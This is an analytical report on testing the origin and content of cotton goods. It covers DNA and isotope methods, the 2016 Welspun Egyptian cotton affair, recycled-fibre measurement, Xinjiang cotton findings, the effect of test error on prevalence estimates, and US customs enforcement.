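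The international standards for cotton DNA are of little use for testing finished goods. ISO's *Molecular biomarkers* (2025), part 1 of the ISO 5354 series, sets out how laboratories should extract DNA from cottonseed, leaves and raw materials derived from them. According to the scope as reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, part 1 does not cover bulk sampling of bales or of processed fabric and yarn, and PCR cannot detect an admixture of genetically modified cotton in fibre. Part 2, ISO's *Molecular biomarkers* (2024), lists DNA sequences for detecting genetic modification and applies to fibre only where a laboratory can extract DNA of high enough quality. The series may help laboratories check organic cotton, which must not be genetically modified, but it does not validate a species test on a bleached bed sheet.

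People in the industry disagreed about whether such a test was possible. *Cotton imposters*, a Down To Earth article on the 2016 Egyptian cotton scandal, cites Cotton Incorporated's view that no physical test could authenticate cotton once it had become yarn.

### The 2009 sweep of bed linen

The best-known figures on mislabelled cotton come from Applied DNA Sciences, which sells the test. In 2009, it tested 29 items of bed linen that it says it selected at random from American luxury shops and websites. It reported that 89 per cent did not comply with their labels. Of all 29 items, 48 per cent were mainly upland cotton and 41 per cent were blends of upland and extra-long-staple cotton.

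Those percentages correspond to about 26 failures out of 29. If the selection was random, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 96 per cent, so the small sample alone does not undermine the conclusion that most such linen was mislabelled. The test and the items are a greater source of uncertainty, because the company's account does not list the products or give error rates. The company also says the labels allow "no tolerance" for other fibre, so the upland cotton in some of the blends may have been only stray fibre left in a mill's machines.

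The company has also described the sample in two ways, once as linens labelled extra-long-staple or Pima and once as linens also labelled "Pure Egyptian Cotton", which would make the sweep evidence about a different claim. The split between mainly upland and blended items is doubtful too. Textile World's *Applied DNA Sciences Launches Enhanced DNA Authentication Quantifying Cotton Species* (2016) presents a new version of the test as able to measure how much of each species a blend contained, rather than just detect the inferior cotton. That suggests the 2009 version could give at best a rough idea of the proportions.

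A case reported by KQED, a Californian broadcaster, offers some corroboration from outside the laboratory. A retailer told David Greenstein, chief executive of the textile company Himatsingka, that the Pima sheets it sold to American retailers were not pure. Greenstein worked with Applied DNA Sciences to test the fabric and concluded that the Chinese spinning mills were responsible. When he presented his evidence to the spinners in China, they admitted that they had mixed in cheaper cotton. Their admission is better evidence that the test could detect real blending than the seller's own statistics, though it concerns one supply chain and cannot confirm the 89 per cent figure. KQED called the research by Applied DNA Sciences "independent", but the company sold the remedy as well as the test.

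### Welspun and the Egyptian cotton seal

By 2016, the size of Egypt's crop also gave reason to doubt labels that promised Egyptian cotton. Cohen reported that Egypt expected to produce 160,000 bales that season, which was less than 0.2 per cent of the world crop and down from 1.4 million bales in 2004/05. Cotton merchants doubted that this was enough to make all the sheets sold as Egyptian cotton. The Cotton Egypt Association, which licenses the country's cotton trademark, said it had tested retail products labelled as Egyptian cotton and found that 90 per cent contained none. The association had an interest in that result, since it was selling a seal of authenticity to solve the problem.

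Welspun, a large Indian maker of sheets and towels, was one holder of the seal. In February 2016 a Welspun executive told a trade publication that the seal assured retailers they would have no compliance problems. *J.C. Penney Is Investigating if It Sold Fake Egyptian Cotton Sheets* (Shen, 2016) reports that Welspun received the seal in April for towels, bed linen and bath rugs, and the association said the products had undergone DNA tests.

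On August 19, 2016, Target (2016) announced that Welspun had used non-Egyptian cotton in its 500-thread-count "Egyptian Cotton" sheets between August 2014 and July 2016. Star Tribune's *Target cuts ties with vendor for deceptively selling Egyptian cotton sheets* reported that about 750,000 sheets were affected. Target withdrew the sheets, offered refunds and ended its relationship with Welspun. It said several suppliers made the same product, but only Welspun had substituted the cotton.

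Welspun lost 42 per cent of its market value in three days. Its managing director, Rajesh Mandawewala, told investors that the fault was "on our side" and concerned the provenance of the fibre. Supply Chain Dive reported that he would not say how it had happened. He did say that Welspun bought cotton, yarn and unfinished fabric from outside vendors, so the substitution could have occurred in the tiers below its own factories. It remains unclear whether Welspun's managers knew of it at the time.

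Other retailers then examined their own stock. Walmart stopped selling Welspun's Egyptian cotton sheets in September and, as Fortune (2016) reported, offered full refunds. It called Welspun's inability to assure it of the cotton's origin "unacceptable" but continued to work with the company. In November a customer sued Walmart, alleging that it had questioned the fibre content of Welspun's products as early as 2008 (Reuters, *Wal-Mart Stores Faces Lawsuit over Fake Egyptian Cotton Sheets*, 2016). Walmart said it would defend itself vigorously.

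The affair cost Welspun a lot of money, but the company survived. Siddiqui's *Egyptian cotton concerns tip Welspun India into loss* reported a loss of 1.48 billion rupees for July to September 2016, compared with a profit of 1.79 billion a year earlier. Welspun set aside about 5 billion rupees ($74 million) for the affair and possible lawsuits. Its chairman blamed outsourcing for making the cotton hard to trace, and said that every client except Target planned to stay. In 2019 Welspun agreed to pay American customers up to $36 million, according to Top Class Actions (2019). According to the settlement notice, PR Newswire's *If you purchased certain Welspun home textile products* (2019), the defendants denied any wrongdoing and agreed to change their marketing.

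No public account establishes that a DNA test exposed the substitution, although people often cite the affair as a success for DNA testing. Target referred only to "an extensive investigation". IndustryWeek's *Scandal Could Be the Unmaking of India's Bedsheet Industry* describes a team at Target's headquarters that spent the summer finding out what the sheets contained, but not how it did so. The complaint against Walmart, as Tassin (2016) summarises it, relies on Target's conclusion and Welspun's admission. Target may well have used a native DNA test, which could have found upland cotton in the sheets. A species test would have missed the substitute if it was extra-long-staple cotton from another country. Target could also have compared Welspun's purchases of Egyptian cotton with its sales.

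The only DNA testing in the public accounts is the association's, and it did not stop the substitution. According to Target's dates, Welspun had been substituting cotton for about 20 months when it received the seal in April 2016, and it continued until July. Nobody has shown that the association tested the sheets that Target sold, and its samples may have been genuine. A certificate based on samples offers little protection against a supplier that makes both genuine and substituted goods, unless somebody keeps taking unannounced samples from the shelves.

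Reuters' *India's Welspun to closely monitor its Egyptian cotton business* (2016) lists DNA tests, vendor audits and wider use of the seal among Welspun's remedies, along with a dedicated buyer in Egypt and a plan for Welspun itself to carry out every stage from buying the cotton to finishing the product. Bringing production in-house would leave Welspun with fewer lower-tier claims to check.

### What an added marker shows

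After the trouble with the spinners, Himatsingka kept them on and began buying Pima that Californian gins had marked. At one gin in Kings County, KQED reported, workers mixed the DNA marker with water, and machines sprayed it as a fog onto the clean cotton just before baling. Laboratories could then use PCR to look for the marker's sequence in the yarn, fabric and finished sheets.

The sprayer at the gin applies the DNA marker as a fog to whatever fibre passes through, so the marker traces the cotton only as far as the sprayer. Applied DNA Sciences told KQED that the marker tracked the cotton to the San Joaquin Valley, but that conclusion depends on the gin accepting only local cotton and on nobody using the marker elsewhere.

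Finding the marker also doesn't show whether other fibre was mixed in later. PCR can detect very few copies of the marker, so a sheet might test positive even if only a small part of it was tagged cotton. The table compares the expected results for four sheets sold as pure, tagged Californian Pima, assuming enough DNA survives finishing for both tests to work.

| Actual content | Native DNA | Marker | Quantity of marker |
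|---|---|---|---|
| All tagged Pima | Extra-long-staple only | Found | Full |
| Half tagged Pima, half upland | Both species | Found | About half |
| Half tagged Pima, half untagged Pima from elsewhere | Extra-long-staple only | Found | About half |
| All untagged Pima from elsewhere | Extra-long-staple only | Not found | None |

A seller who dilutes tagged Pima with Pima from another country would pass both a species test and a simple search for the marker. Measuring the quantity of the marker could expose the dilution. If the gin applies *d* copies to each gram of cotton, a fraction *r* survives processing, and the laboratory measures *m* copies per gram, the share of tagged fibre is

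*f* = *m* / (*d* × *r*)

The result depends heavily on *r*. If the gin applied 1,000 copies per gram and a tenth survived, a reading of 50 would mean that half the fibre was tagged. If a harsher bleach left only a twentieth, the same reading would mean that all the fibre was tagged. A laboratory can reduce this uncertainty by putting fully tagged cloth through the same treatment and comparing the readings. Uneven spraying adds further error.

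Small dilutions are hard to detect even with such a control. Each qPCR cycle roughly doubles the copies, so a half-tagged sheet crosses the threshold one cycle later than a fully tagged one. For a sheet that is 90 per cent tagged, the delay is only 0.15 cycles, which ordinary variation between repeat runs could hide.

Applied DNA Sciences says compliance among its commercial samples rose quickly to 100 per cent after tagging began. But its customers introduced strict storage, labelling, inspections and frequent DNA tests at the same time. The spinners also knew by then that their yarn would be tested, which may have mattered as much as the marker.

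Added DNA markers now survive better in finished goods, at least in the cases that suppliers publicise. FIT's *Tagging DNA Fibers* explains that companies first used markers in bed linen and avoided denim for fear that harsh washing would remove them. Circle Economy Foundation's *Haelixa* describes a later pilot at Soorty, a denim mill in Pakistan, where the marker company Haelixa sprayed its product onto discarded garments. The mill shredded them, mixed the fibre with new cotton and made it into jeans fabric and garments. Tests using qPCR detected the marker at each stage. This showed that some of the old clothing had reached the new garments, but the account does not state how much.

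Haelixa was still active in November 2025, when FashionUnited's *Haelixa and New Focus Textiles deliver forensic proof of recycled cotton* reported its work with another producer of recycled cotton. It matters to brands that a marker supplier stays in business, because a laboratory can find a marker only if it has the matching primers. Laboratories can read and manufacture short DNA sequences, so preventing counterfeits depends largely on how well the supplier hides or protects the sequence. Recycling Magazine's *Recycled cotton verification with DNA technology* nevertheless repeats the claim that Haelixa's marker cannot be copied.

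### Measuring recycled cotton without DNA

A marker can verify recycled cotton only if someone sprays it onto the waste before it is shredded. Ten Berge, Temmink and colleagues tried instead to recognise mechanically recycled fibre by its damage, in *An analytical toolbox to verify the presence, quantity and origin of recycled cotton* (2026). Their three methods use no DNA, and "origin" in the title means whether the waste came from used clothing or from unused goods and factory scraps, not where the cotton grew. They accept that tracers could measure recycled content if firms had precise dosing equipment and reliable tracking.

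The researchers first tried microscopy. They photographed 100 fibre ends from a yarn with recycled cotton and 100 from a yarn of new cotton, and asked four people to classify them without knowing which yarn each came from. The four agreed on only 61 of the 200 images. Among those, 91 per cent of the ends from the recycled yarn were damaged, but so were 66 per cent of the ends from the new yarn, because carding and spinning also damage fibre. The researchers concluded that microscopy could help to confirm that a yarn contains recycled cotton but could not measure how much.

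The researchers estimated the amount by measuring fibre lengths, since shredding shortens fibres. They had made four yarns themselves, so they could publish a comparison of their estimates with the known contents, which the sellers of DNA tests have not done.

| Yarn | Recycled fibre put in | Estimate from fibre length |
|---|---|---|
| Unused denim and polyester | 30% | 20% |
| Used knitwear and polyester | 60% | 53% |
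| Unused denim and lyocell | 33% | 41% |
| Used knitwear, new cotton and polyester | 33% | 29% |

The estimates were accurate to within about ten percentage points, which would be enough to detect a shirt labelled half recycled that contained no recycled fibre, but not to settle a dispute over 25 or 30 per cent. The researchers also needed to know how many types of fibre to expect, and for the three-part yarn they took that number from the label, which is the claim the test is meant to check.

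The last method measures the length of the cellulose molecules, which washing and wear shorten. Ten Berge and colleagues took an average of fewer than 1,600 units as a sign of used clothing. Unblended recycled fibre fell on the expected side of that threshold, but the yarn that mixed used knitwear with new cotton gave averages of 1,741 and 1,962, because the new cotton's longer molecules raised the average. As in isotope tests, a blend can give results that resemble those of a material it does not contain.

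The researchers also tested two commercial fabrics. One, a khaki workwear fabric, was labelled as containing recycled cotton from both used and unused textiles, but three samples averaged around 1,800 units, which suggested that little of the cotton came from used clothing. The researchers could not check this conclusion because the manufacturer had not disclosed the actual proportions.

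## Tests of clothing on sale for Xinjiang cotton

Anyone can buy a shirt and send it to an isotope laboratory, so outsiders can check a brand's promise to avoid Xinjiang cotton without the brand's help. Journalists, campaigners, two American laboratories and a group of Swedish health authorities have made such tests public since 2022. All reported finding Xinjiang cotton, but they chose samples in different ways and for different purposes, so their percentages are not comparable.

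### Clothes from named brands

Reporters from the German broadcaster NDR needed samples of Xinjiang cotton to compare with clothes, because Agroisolab, the laboratory they approached, had no Chinese samples in its study of dyed and bleached cloth. According to zenith, a friend of Rune Steenberg, an anthropologist who advised the reporters, bought cotton in Kashgar, and it reached Berlin hidden in a carpet. One of the later samples, from a source in Hong Kong, came with documents showing that the seller was the 123rd Regiment of the Bingtuan, a paramilitary organisation that runs parts of Xinjiang. Agroisolab found that all the samples had similar isotope signatures, which differed significantly from those of cotton from Turkey, India and other parts of China.

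The reporters then searched trade databases for clothes with a likely connection to Xinjiang. They picked a Hugo Boss blouse because its Chinese manufacturer had already faced allegations of forced labour. An Adidas T-shirt came from a Vietnamese company that belonged to a Chinese group, and a Jack Wolfskin shirt came from an Indonesian company that bought large quantities of fabric in China. The reporters sent these three garments and 22 other items to Agroisolab.

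The laboratory reported Xinjiang cotton in products from Adidas, Puma, Hugo Boss, Jack Wolfskin and Tom Tailor, so at least five of the roughly 25 garments must have tested positive. zenith does not give the exact number. ECCHR's *Adidas, Hugo Boss, Puma and Co* (2022), a summary by a human rights law organisation in Berlin, adds that some of the clothes with Xinjiang cotton came from countries such as Vietnam and Indonesia, so a shopper who avoided "Made in China" labels could still have bought them.

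Adidas replied that it bought cotton only from other countries. Puma said no Xinjiang cotton went into its products, "based on all the information we have gathered" and on its traceability and controls. Hugo Boss said it did not tolerate forced labour but would not say whether it could rule out cotton from the region. Jack Wolfskin did not address the cotton's origin but said its suppliers knew they had to provide supply-chain data and certificates. Tom Tailor did not answer.

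None of the replies that zenith quotes mentions a laboratory test of the garments. The brands relied on information from their suppliers, which the reporters were trying to check.

Bloomberg used the same laboratory in 2022 to test clothes from Shein, the Chinese online retailer. A search for "cotton" on Shein's American website produced about 60,000 items. The reporters chose six and ordered them in two batches, in March and July. According to Prasso, Agroisolab compared the six items with two samples from Xinjiang. One was fabric from an American clothing company with operations in China, and the other was already in the laboratory's possession.

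A pair of trousers and a blouse from the first batch matched both samples closely. Shorts and a dress from the second batch varied slightly more, but Markus Boner, who runs Agroisolab, still considered a Xinjiang origin very likely. A sweatshirt was probably a blend of Xinjiang cotton and another material, and a T-shirt was polyester. The laboratory also ruled out, with a probability of more than 95 per cent, several other origins, including India, Egypt, Australia, the United States and the Chinese province of Shandong.

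Shein said it took steps to comply with local laws, but it did not dispute the results or say whether it used Xinjiang cotton. Its failure to deny the results is weak evidence that they were right because, as Prasso points out, either answer would have hurt the company. An admission could have put off customers, and a denial could have angered the Chinese government.

The latest test of a named brand involved dolls' clothes. Labubu is a toy monster sold by Pop Mart, a Chinese company, and some versions wear cotton T-shirts. In June 2025 Testrigin, a testing company in Taiwan, reported finding Xinjiang cotton in samples from one doll. Testrigin was working for Campaign for Uyghurs, an American advocacy group that wants the United States to ban Pop Mart's products. The group took its evidence to US customs that August and also worked with The New York Times (Campaign for Uyghurs, 2026).

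The newspaper bought 20 dolls listed as containing cotton, some from Pop Mart and others from sellers such as Amazon and eBay. Its reporters checked the QR codes to exclude counterfeits and gave the dolls to outside experts. Clothing from 16 of the 20 contained Xinjiang cotton, according to News Times' *Some Labubu dolls contain cotton banned by US law on forced labour* (2026), a reprint of the article. The experts asked to remain anonymous, and the article does not describe their method. Victims of Communism's *What's Inside The Blind Box?*, a briefing by another campaign group, states that the experts used isotopes.

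Pop Mart promised to investigate and said only a small percentage of its dolls wore cotton. It also said it was working to replace cotton with other materials in its products for the American market. That would solve its problem with US customs even if it never found out how the cotton had entered its supply chain.

### The study of 822 products

The tests of named brands were too small and too selective to show how common Xinjiang cotton is in shops. For that, people cite a study by Stratum Reservoir, which made the isotope measurements, and Applied DNA Sciences. It found Xinjiang cotton in 19 per cent of the 822 cotton products tested between February 2023 and March 2024.

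Fashion Dive, which obtained the report, lists yarn, fabric, clothing, shoes and cotton swabs among the samples. Some came from American shops and from online brands that ship to the United States, but the laboratories declined to name any of them.

About a third of the positive products contained only Xinjiang cotton, and the rest were blends. Of the blends, 42 per cent also contained Brazilian cotton and 40 per cent American. Those shares are less certain than the headline figure, because a laboratory must assume which regions to consider before it can identify the cottons in a blend. Just Style's *Xinjiang cotton widespread despite US UFLPA legislation* describes the blends as Xinjiang cotton mixed with cotton from the claimed origin, which suggests that the laboratories may have relied on the seller's claim to identify the second cotton.

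Of the positive samples that claimed a single origin, 57 per cent were labelled as purely American cotton. This base, which Fashion Dive reports correctly, excludes products with no origin claim or with several countries on the label. *Banned Chinese cotton found in 19% of US and global retailers' merchandise*, McLymore's Reuters report, wrongly gives the figure as a share of all positive items, as does Just Style. Many readers will therefore have overestimated how often the products claimed to be American cotton.

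The difference could be large. Fifty-seven per cent would be 89 products if all 156 positive products had claimed a single origin, but 44 if only half had. The press reports do not give the number, and Applied DNA Sciences' *CertainT Market Insight 2023-2024 Report*, the company's online summary, says only that the United States and Brazil were the most commonly claimed origins among the positives.

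The 57 per cent figure leaves out all the products that passed, so even with the right base it is not the share of American-cotton labels that are false. If, for example, 400 of the 822 products had claimed to be purely American cotton and 60 of those had tested positive, 15 per cent of the claims would have been false. American origin may be the most common false claim simply because it is the most common claim on goods sold in the United States.

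McLymore's report also refers to "traces" of Xinjiang cotton. But isotope tests can easily miss a small amount mixed with other cotton, so most of the true positives probably contained a good deal more than a trace.

MeiLin Wan, then in charge of textiles at Applied DNA Sciences, told The Business of Fashion that one in five products in a reader's wardrobe or kitchen "could have Xinjiang cotton". That assumes the 822 products were a fair sample of what people own. A random sample of that size would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 16 to 22 per cent, but the company's summary does not describe a random selection. Since the samples included yarn and fabric, some may have come from suppliers rather than shops. Suppliers with doubts about their cotton may be more likely to have it tested, while those that know it comes from Xinjiang may be less likely, so the result could be too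 high or too low.

### How test errors change the 19 per cent

Some of the 156 positives may be false, and some of the 666 negatives may contain Xinjiang cotton. If *p* is the true prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of products that test positive is

*a* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

The first term is the true positives and the second the false ones. The study reported *a*, and solving for *p* gives

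*p* = (*a* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

The two laboratories did not publish their error rates, so any calculation has to assume them. If the sensitivity is 90 per cent and the specificity is 95 per cent, the true prevalence is 0.14 / 0.85, or about 16.5 per cent. The share of positives that are real is *sp* / *a*, or 78 per cent. The table keeps the sensitivity at 90 per cent and varies the specificity.

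| Assumed specificity | True prevalence | Positives that are real | False positives among the 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20.2% | 96% | 7 |
| 95% | 16.5% | 78% | 34 |
| 90% | 11.3% | 53% | 73 |
| 85% | 5.3% | 25% | 117 |
| 81% | 0% | 0% | 156 |

If the tests' specificity were 85 per cent rather than 95 per cent, the estimated share of products containing Xinjiang cotton would be two thirds lower, and three out of four positive results would be false. If specificity were 81 per cent, the laboratories would have reported the same 19 per cent of products as positive even if none had contained any Xinjiang cotton.

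Sensitivity affects the reliability of a positive result much less than specificity does. The test's sensitivity may well be below 90 per cent, since so many products are blends. If it were 60 per cent and the specificity 95 per cent, the true prevalence would be about 25 per cent, higher than the study reported, and 80 per cent of the positives would be correct.

The lowest rows of the table are hard to reconcile with Xinjiang's large share of the world crop. Shawn Bhimani, a supply-chain researcher at Northeastern University, told The Business of Fashion that the amount of Xinjiang cotton entering the United States in finished products had not changed much since the ban. US customs used isotope tests on a smaller set of shoes and clothes and found Xinjiang cotton in 15 per cent. The true prevalence therefore seems more likely to be between 10 and 25 per cent than near zero. But that judgement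 relies on trade data as well as the test, and the customs figure could share the test's errors.

A retailer that learns one of its shirts has tested positive cannot tell from the 19 per cent figure whether the chance of a false alarm is 4 per cent or 75 per cent.

### Samples chosen on suspicion

NDR selected garments because their manufacturers had Chinese connections, and the Times tested products from a company that campaigners had already accused. The results therefore do not show what share of Adidas shirts or Pop Mart dolls contains Xinjiang cotton, and neither investigation claimed to estimate it. Both set out to check whether a brand's products contained any, and one correct positive is enough to refute a claim that none do.

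Choosing suspicious garments to test also makes each positive result more credible. In the table, where about 5 per cent of products contained Xinjiang cotton, only about a quarter of positives were correct for a test with the poorer pair of error rates, 90 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity. If half the garments tested contained Xinjiang cotton, 86 per cent of the same test's positives would be correct.

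Test error could still explain NDR's result, because zenith does not report how many of the 25 garments tested positive. If none had contained Xinjiang cotton, a test with 85 per cent specificity would have wrongly flagged about four of them. Five positives would therefore be consistent with test error alone, whereas 15 would be very hard to explain that way.

The Labubu result does not have that weakness. The same test would wrongly flag about three of 20 clean dolls, and 16 false positives would be practically impossible if the errors were independent. They may not be independent, because the 16 dolls came from two product lines and three factories, so many of the T-shirts may have been cut from the same few rolls of cloth. If the experts were wrong about one roll, they would have been wrong about every shirt cut from it. The 16 results may therefore be equivalent to only a few independent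 tests.

### The reference cotton

The journalists compared garments with only a few samples from Xinjiang, a region more than four times the size of Germany. The NDR samples did come from different parts of it, Kashgar in the south-west and the 123rd Regiment, whose division is in the north. Their similarity suggests that Xinjiang cotton has a fairly consistent signature, but a handful of samples cannot show how much it varies between harvests.

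Bloomberg also relied on an American company's claim about the origin of its reference fabric, and that company probably did not grow the cotton. If the company was wrong, a match with the fabric would mean little. The match with Agroisolab's own Xinjiang sample reduces this concern, but the laboratory may have acquired that sample during the NDR investigation, in which case the two sets of results are not fully independent.

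If a laboratory's Xinjiang samples cover too narrow a range, it will mostly miss Xinjiang cotton that falls outside that range. False alarms, where cotton from elsewhere is identified as Xinjiang cotton, depend more on the laboratory's samples from other places. Boner told NDR that the Xinjiang signatures were "unique" and distinct even from those of other Chinese regions. To establish that, a laboratory would need plenty of samples from similar places. Prasso does not name Uzbekistan, where growing conditions are similar, among the excluded regions.

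This gap matters less than it seems for a shirt made from Chinese fabric, because the buyer should already have suspected Xinjiang cotton and the isotope result only had to confirm it. A mill that had actually bought Uzbek cotton would have better grounds to complain, and it should be able to ask the laboratory how many Uzbek samples it had and how many of them would have tested as Xinjiang cotton.

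Testrigin in Taiwan and the experts in the newspaper's test both reported Xinjiang cotton in Labubu dolls. This is some evidence that the findings do not depend on one laboratory's collection of reference cotton, but the experts are anonymous, so readers cannot check whether they had their own.

More reference cotton will be difficult to obtain. On August 5, 2026, China's commerce ministry banned organisations and individuals in China from dealing with six American entities, including both laboratories behind the 2024 study. According to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026), the ministry said the six had supported unlawful sanctions over Xinjiang. Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers*, an analysis for American importers, notes that the order does not describe any particular test or report, so it is not evidence of an error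 in the 2024 study. Journalists had to hide cotton in a carpet even before the order, and Mondaq expects the order to cause trouble for anyone collecting samples at Chinese sites.

### Laboratories that sell the tests

The laboratories behind the 2024 study had a financial interest in an alarming result. They had been partners since 2021, when Applied DNA Sciences announced it would use Stratum Reservoir's isotope analysis to confirm its own cotton DNA tests. The summary of their 2024 report recommends greater use of DNA tagging, cotton DNA tests and isotope tests, and notes that American firms offer all three. Agroisolab gained publicity from the NDR and Bloomberg investigations.

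A laboratory's commercial interest is a reason to check its results, but not to dismiss them. Its incentives also partly offset each other, because a high rate of Xinjiang cotton gives importers a reason to buy tests, but a laboratory that wrongly flags its customers' goods will soon lose those customers. In the tests of named brands, journalists chose the garments, so Agroisolab could not have picked the ones most likely to make headlines.

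The 2024 study's secrecy about retailers is harder to defend. When NDR named Adidas and Puma, the companies could reply, and a sceptic could buy the same kind of shirt and have it tested elsewhere. Neither is possible with the 822 products. There is a case for withholding the names, because a single swatch with an unknown chance of error is weak evidence for accusing a shop, and the study was meant to estimate how widespread the cotton was. But the laboratories could have removed the names and published a table of each product's type, place of purchase, claimed origin and isotope values, so that outsiders could check the classifications and the 57 per cent figure.

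Applied DNA Sciences is unlikely to fill the gap. It told customers in a letter that it would accept no more samples for isotope testing after March 19, 2025, and referred them to Stratum Reservoir's laboratory and to GenuTrace, a new firm founded by Wan. *A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a May 2026 stock-market filing in which the company, by then called BNB Plus, described itself mainly as a holder of cryptocurrency.

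Other laboratories work for the companies whose goods an outsider might want to test. Bloomberg first asked Oritain, a London-based laboratory that uses the same type of analysis as Agroisolab, to do its testing. Oritain declined, citing a conflict of interest. It had started working for Shein that year to help the company run a traceable supply chain and comply with the law. Neither Oritain nor Shein would discuss the results of Oritain's tests.

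By declining, Oritain avoided publicly judging its own client, and Bloomberg could still go to another laboratory. Private testing can also help, since a retailer that finds Xinjiang cotton in a sample can drop the supplier before the clothes go on sale. But the client controls the results. Shein could publish clean results and withhold any others, so outsiders should give little weight to the mere fact that a brand employs a laboratory. A brand could make its testing more convincing by agreeing in advance to publish every result and by letting someone else choose which garments to test.

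The buyer of a disputed shirt could address most of these worries about motive by cutting the shirt in half and sending one half to the laboratory under a code number, along with pieces of clothing known to contain no Xinjiang cotton. If the laboratory reported Xinjiang cotton in those pieces, the buyer would know that the test was unreliable. The buyer would keep the other half of the shirt sealed so that a second laboratory could test it if the brand objected. Neither zenith nor Prasso mentions such controls.

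### From a positive result to a mill

If a positive result is correct, the garment contains some cotton grown in Xinjiang, and the brand's claim that it contains none is false, whatever the suppliers' paperwork shows. The test does not identify who introduced the cotton. A spinner may have bought Xinjiang bales and lied about them, a fabric mill may have substituted cheaper yarn, or a trader may have sold both of them cotton with a false certificate.

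Wan told Fashion Dive that a company that tests only finished goods will never know where in its supply chain the problem lies. It would also have to test at each stage. If the yarn tests negative and the fabric tests positive, the Xinjiang cotton entered at the fabric mill, provided that the samples came from the same production run. If the yarn already tests positive, suspicion falls on the spinner or its sources. This tracing requires suppliers to keep samples and hand them over, which an outsider who bought a shirt in a shop cannot demand.

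The Times went a step further with the dolls, using their tags and boxes to trace the 16 with Xinjiang cotton to three factories in south-eastern China that contractors ran for Pop Mart. These were the last factories in the chain, and the finding does not show that they chose the cotton or knew where it came from.

When a test finds Xinjiang cotton in their products, suppliers often say they did not know it was there. In late 2025 four Swedish regions, which run the country's health care, began a pilot project to see whether isotope tests could verify the origin of the cotton they buy. They tested about 50 dressings, textiles and items of work clothing, according to *Nästan var fjärde testad bomullsprodukt i vården kommer från riskområden*, an article in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling. In 13 samples, or about 26 per cent, the cotton came from areas that the regions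 considered risky. Xinjiang was only one of these areas, so the share with Xinjiang cotton may have been much lower.

No supplier admitted to knowingly buying cotton from a risk area. Erik Adriansson, from the regions' sustainable procurement office, thought the explanation was that firms seldom buy from growers and get their cotton on markets that mix origins. The regions did not conclude that anyone had used forced labour. They asked the suppliers to review their sources, produce certificates of origin and explain how they would reduce the risk. This is a sensible use of an imperfect test, because an honest supplier that gets a false positive has to do some paperwork but doesn't lose its contract. However, it relies on the same sort of documents that had already failed to reveal the cotton's origin.

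Global Times rightly objects that isotope tests do not examine recruitment, wages or the workplace. American politicians have sometimes ignored this limit. In *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release about the dolls from the House Select Committee on China, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that people were making "these toys" against their will, but the test concerned only the cotton in the dolls' T-shirts.

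The Times's information about the people who assembled the dolls came from interviews. China Labor Watch, an advocacy group, spoke to dozens of workers at one of the three factories, in Jiangxi province, and alleged that some lacked proper contracts and that underage workers lacked protection. Those would be breaches of labour law, but not the state-imposed forced labour that the US ban is meant to address. Pop Mart said it had since commissioned an independent audit of the factory.

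The legal effect of a positive test depends on where the garment is sold. In the United States, a positive test brings it under the import ban's presumption of forced labour. Germany had no such ban in 2022, so the NDR results contradicted the brands' public assurances without making the clothes illegal. ECCHR had filed a criminal complaint against the heads of several German textile companies in September 2021, months before the tests, but prosecutors had not opened an investigation. ECCHR called the results "important additional evidence" and hoped they would give the complaint new urgency. But its lawyer, Miriam Saage-Maass, claimed only that a company with Xinjiang cotton in its clothes could not rule out that the cotton was produced under duress.

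## Customs testing and its use in enforcement

Customs officers, unlike journalists, can stop a shipment when they find Xinjiang cotton in it. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has paid for isotope tests of cotton goods since 2020. The main public results come from documents that Reuters obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Thirteen positives in 86 tests

CBP collected clothes and shoes on December 22, 2022, April 11, 2023 and May 23, 2023. According to the Reuters report published by BusinessLive, 13 of the 86 tests, or 15 per cent, were "consistent" with Xinjiang. The items included jeans, boxer shorts, dresses and baby clothes, and one of the positives was a cotton and polyester "Mickey T-shirt". CBP redacted the names of the brands and the laboratory.

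Ten of the 13 positives were among the 37 items collected in May, and only three were among the 49 items in the two earlier batches. If items in every batch had been equally likely to test positive, the chance of ten or more of the positives falling in the May batch would have been less than 1%. The officers may have become better at choosing suspect goods, or several of the May items may have come from the same shipment. A different laboratory or reference library could also explain the increase.

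If the 86 items were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 9 to 24 per cent. But CBP did not tell Reuters how it had selected them, and it had said that June that it gave priority to "the highest-risk goods". A confidence interval accounts for chance in random sampling, not for targeted selection, so the result gives no estimate for imports as a whole unless the selection rule is known. If all 86 items came from the riskiest tenth of clothing imports, and the other nine tenths contained no Xinjiang cotton, the share across all imports would be 1.5 per cent. If officers had left out shipments that they could already stop because of their paperwork, the true share could be above 15 per cent.

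Laura Murphy, whose study of cotton laundering is discussed earlier, told Reuters that anything above zero "should be a real warning". That is fair if most of the positives are correct, since the law allows no Xinjiang cotton. But a test with 90 per cent specificity would wrongly flag about nine of 86 clean garments.

The cost of the tests is also unclear. Barnabi reported in *Testing reveals cotton sourced from forced labor in China available for purchase* that CBP had tested only 86 samples for $1.3 million, which would be about $15,000 each. But Reuters reported that CBP had paid $1.3 million to one laboratory, Oritain, for all cotton analysis since 2020, and CBP did not confirm that Oritain had tested these three batches. Oritain also had contracts with Victoria's Secret, Ralph Lauren and Shein, so CBP was buying tests from a firm that worked for importers CBP might need to investigate.

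### From suspicion to release or exclusion

Officials at a port can request a test if they receive an allegation about a shipment or suspect a link to Xinjiang, according to Eric Choy, then CBP's executive director for trade remedy and law enforcement. He told Reuters in 2023 that testing was not yet a "routine process". A case can therefore run from start to finish without a laboratory. McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026), in *New Compliance Tools*, a summary by lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe the current procedure, into which a test fits as follows:

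1. CBP selects a shipment and may send a sample of the goods to a laboratory.
2. If it suspects a link to Xinjiang or to a firm on the government's list, it can detain the goods. The importer then has 30 days to respond.
3. The importer submits documents through an online portal. These must show that the law does not apply to the goods or rebut the presumption of forced labour.
4. CBP releases the goods or excludes them from the country.

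If CBP has already determined that the link exists, it excludes the goods without first detaining them. The importer can export them, destroy them, or protest within 180 days. A finding that cotton is consistent with Xinjiang origin would seem to justify suspicion rather than a determination, because it does not rule out other origins.

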